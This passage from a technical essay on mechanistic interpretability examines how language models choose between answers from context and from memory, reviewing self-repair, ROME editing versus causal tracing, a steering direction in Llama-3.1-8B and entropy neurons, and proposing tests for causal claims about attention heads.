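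Self-repair therefore weakens negative results more than positive ones. If removing a head switches the answer despite any compensation, the head had some influence, at least under the replacement used. But a head may have contributed a great deal even when removing it leaves the answer unchanged, because other parts of the model may have compensated.

### Why successful steering need not find the mechanism

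Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 1, and a head normally lowers that lead by 0.05. Removing the head raises the lead only to 1.05. Multiplying its output by 40 lowers the lead to −0.95, and the model answers "Paris". Researchers can therefore control the answer through a head that plays almost no part in the model's normal choice. The single-head experiment in Pythia, which reversed a head's output, has this weakness in a milder form.

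Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested how well the location of a fact predicts where researchers can change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's vectors and then restored the normal outputs of about five neighbouring feed-forward layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers:

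$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

For example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and 0.001 after noise is added to the subject. If restoring the original activations in some layers raises the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5, because half of the lost probability has been recovered.

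They then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make the model give a false answer. If facts were easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative in layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

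Part of the reason may be that ROME works at almost every layer. In every layer tested except the last, edits achieved over 96 percent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, which leaves little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation. It explained the most in a task built to resemble tracing, where the edited model had to give the true answer despite noise added to the subject.

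Hase and colleagues' explanation is that a strong edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added. Editing finds where a change can alter the output, which may not be where tracing finds that the model carries the fact. They conclude that a successful edit may provide no further evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location.

These experiments changed the weights of feed-forward layers, so they don't measure how well localisation works for heads. In the capital-city experiments, heads chosen by path patching were much better targets for pruning than heads chosen by gradients, so locating heads can help to control a model. But it is doubtful that successful control reveals how the model normally works. Locating components first and then steering them remains a common approach, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues organises the field around it. The survey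 describes localising as finding the components that cause a behaviour, and lists analysing the size of activations as one method, though size alone can't establish cause.

### A single direction in the residual stream

Something other than the heads with strong effects may determine whether a model answers from context or from memory. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the residual stream. They used pairs of prompts with the same question and the same false statement as context. One prompt instructed the model to ignore the context, and the other instructed it to use only the context. The model got a pair right if it answered the first from memory and the second from the context. After fine-tuning on such pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got about 90 to 95 percent of them right.

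The researchers first replaced the outputs of whole attention blocks at the answer position with those from the run with the opposite instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But when they switched the model to the context answer, the probability of that answer stayed low until after layer 24. This suggests that the earlier layers add information about which source to use, and later layers retrieve the answer from that source. Transferring either answer between prompts required patching layer 24.

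They then searched for a single direction that represents the choice. With $h$ for the residual stream after layer 16 and $u$ for a vector of length 1, they replaced $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u.$$

This replaces the component of $h$ along $u$ with a chosen value $c$ and leaves all other directions unchanged. The researchers trained $u$ so that swapping this component between two paired prompts would swap the answers. Then they removed the instruction from the prompts and set $c$ to 6 for the context answer and −6 for the memory answer. The fine-tuned model got 83 percent of pairs right this way, compared with 95 percent with written instructions.

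The steering result is evidence that $u$ can control the model's answers. But because the researchers optimised $u$ to switch answers, they might have found a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Two other results suggest that the model does use it. The same direction worked in the instruct model before fine-tuning, with 73 percent of pairs right. And the better a version of the model followed the instructions, the further apart its values along $u$ were for the two instructions in normal runs, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers also found comparable directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

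The direction $u$ could still represent an instruction rather than the outcome of a conflict between context and memory. Minder and colleagues leave open whether it affects other kinds of instruction-following. If the model decides between context and memory along $u$, then when a prompt contains a false statement and no instruction, the model's own value along $u$ should be higher before it answers from context than before it answers from memory.

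Patching only the outputs of attention blocks was enough to switch the answer, so some heads in layers 12 to 16 probably write the value along $u$. These heads would have little direct effect on the score of "Rome" or "Paris", because later layers supply the answer. Direct logit attribution would therefore tend to miss them and pick out the late heads that carry out the choice.

### Entropy neurons in the last layer

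*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) examined entropy neurons as a possible influence near the model's output. These feed-forward neurons change how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, with little effect on how those words rank. Earlier work had found that induction heads affect entropy neurons, which suggested that the neurons might regulate copying.

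The researchers picked 12 such neurons from the last layer of Phi-1.5, and similarly small groups in four other models, all with output vectors that lie mostly in directions that hardly affect the scores. Each prompt makes a false statement and then repeats it without the last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The researchers had first recorded each model's answer without the false statement, so the statement contradicts a stored answer. In its place they put an answer to which the model assigned a very low probability.

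They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and noted whether the answer now came from memory, from the context or from neither. The table gives the percentage of all answers that changed source, then figures for two specific changes. The numbers in brackets are averages for 100 random groups of neurons. The last column repeats the first measure with each activation set to a high value, which is three standard deviations above the average or the neuron's maximum, whichever is lower.

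| Model | Any change of source | Memory to context | Neither to context | Any change, high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) | 7.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) | 1.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) | 99.5 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that these neurons suppress copying and play a significant role in choosing the source. The total effect was larger than for 91 to 99 percent of the random groups, but it changed at most 1 percent of answers. In most of the models, the answers that switched to the context had mainly matched neither source before. Switches from memory to context clearly exceeded the random level only in Mistral-7B. The neurons may therefore influence copying somewhat, but this is weak evidence that they settle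 conflicts between memory and context.

Such neurons should have small effects. The researchers always took the model's most probable word, and making the probabilities more even or less even can't change which word that is. Any change in the chosen word must come from the rest of the neuron's output, and is most likely when the top two words are nearly tied.

The last column shows most clearly how much the replacement value matters. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the values of the same neurons changes the source of either 0.5 or 99.5 percent of answers, depending on the replacement value. In GPT-2, using each neuron's most common value instead of its average raises the figure from 0.3 to 93.8 percent. Changes this large may simply mean that the model has stopped working normally.

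### Tests of a causal claim

To show that a head settles conflicts between context and memory, researchers would first have to confirm that the model has stored the answer that the context contradicts, and use the controls for length, relevance and copying. They would also need results from the further tests listed in the table.

| Test | Expected result if the head settles the conflict |
|---|---|
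| Measure its contribution to each answer's score on new conflict prompts | The balance, direct or through later layers, differs between prompts that end in "Rome" and in "Paris" |
| Exchange its output between two runs that end in different answers | The answers switch in both directions, and rarely become a third answer |
| Use several replacements, and random heads from the same layers | The head ranks high each time, and random heads have much less effect |
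| Remove it with later components free to respond, then held at their normal outputs | Any gap between the results comes from components that researchers can identify |
| Remove it together with heads that may do the same job | The combined effect shows whether one head or a group decides |
| Change the topic, the wording and the false answer | The head keeps its role, or loses it in a way that its attention and output explain |

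Exchanging a head's outputs between two runs has the advantage of using only values the model has produced. Both runs should concern the same fact and the same false answer. They could use two wordings that lead the model to opposite answers, like those found for Qwen3-14B. Exchanging the outputs of other heads would serve as a control for the effect of the wording.

The size of a head's contribution also predicts how many answers the exchange should switch. Suppose a head adds 1.4 to the lead of "Rome" in runs where the model answers "Rome" and 0.2 in runs where it answers "Paris". If the rest of the model doesn't respond, replacing the head's output in a "Rome" run with its output from a "Paris" run should lower the lead by 1.2. The answer should then switch only where "Rome" led by less than 1.2. If 30 percent of the prompts have such a small lead, the head on its own can account for about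 30 percent of the choices. If many more answers switch, the head must also act through later components.

Researchers can test such a route by blocking it. For a head in layers 12 to 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, they could exchange the head's output while holding constant the residual stream's value along Minder's direction. If the answer no longer switches, the head acts through that direction. If it still switches, the head affects the answer by another route, and the direction is at most part of the mechanism.
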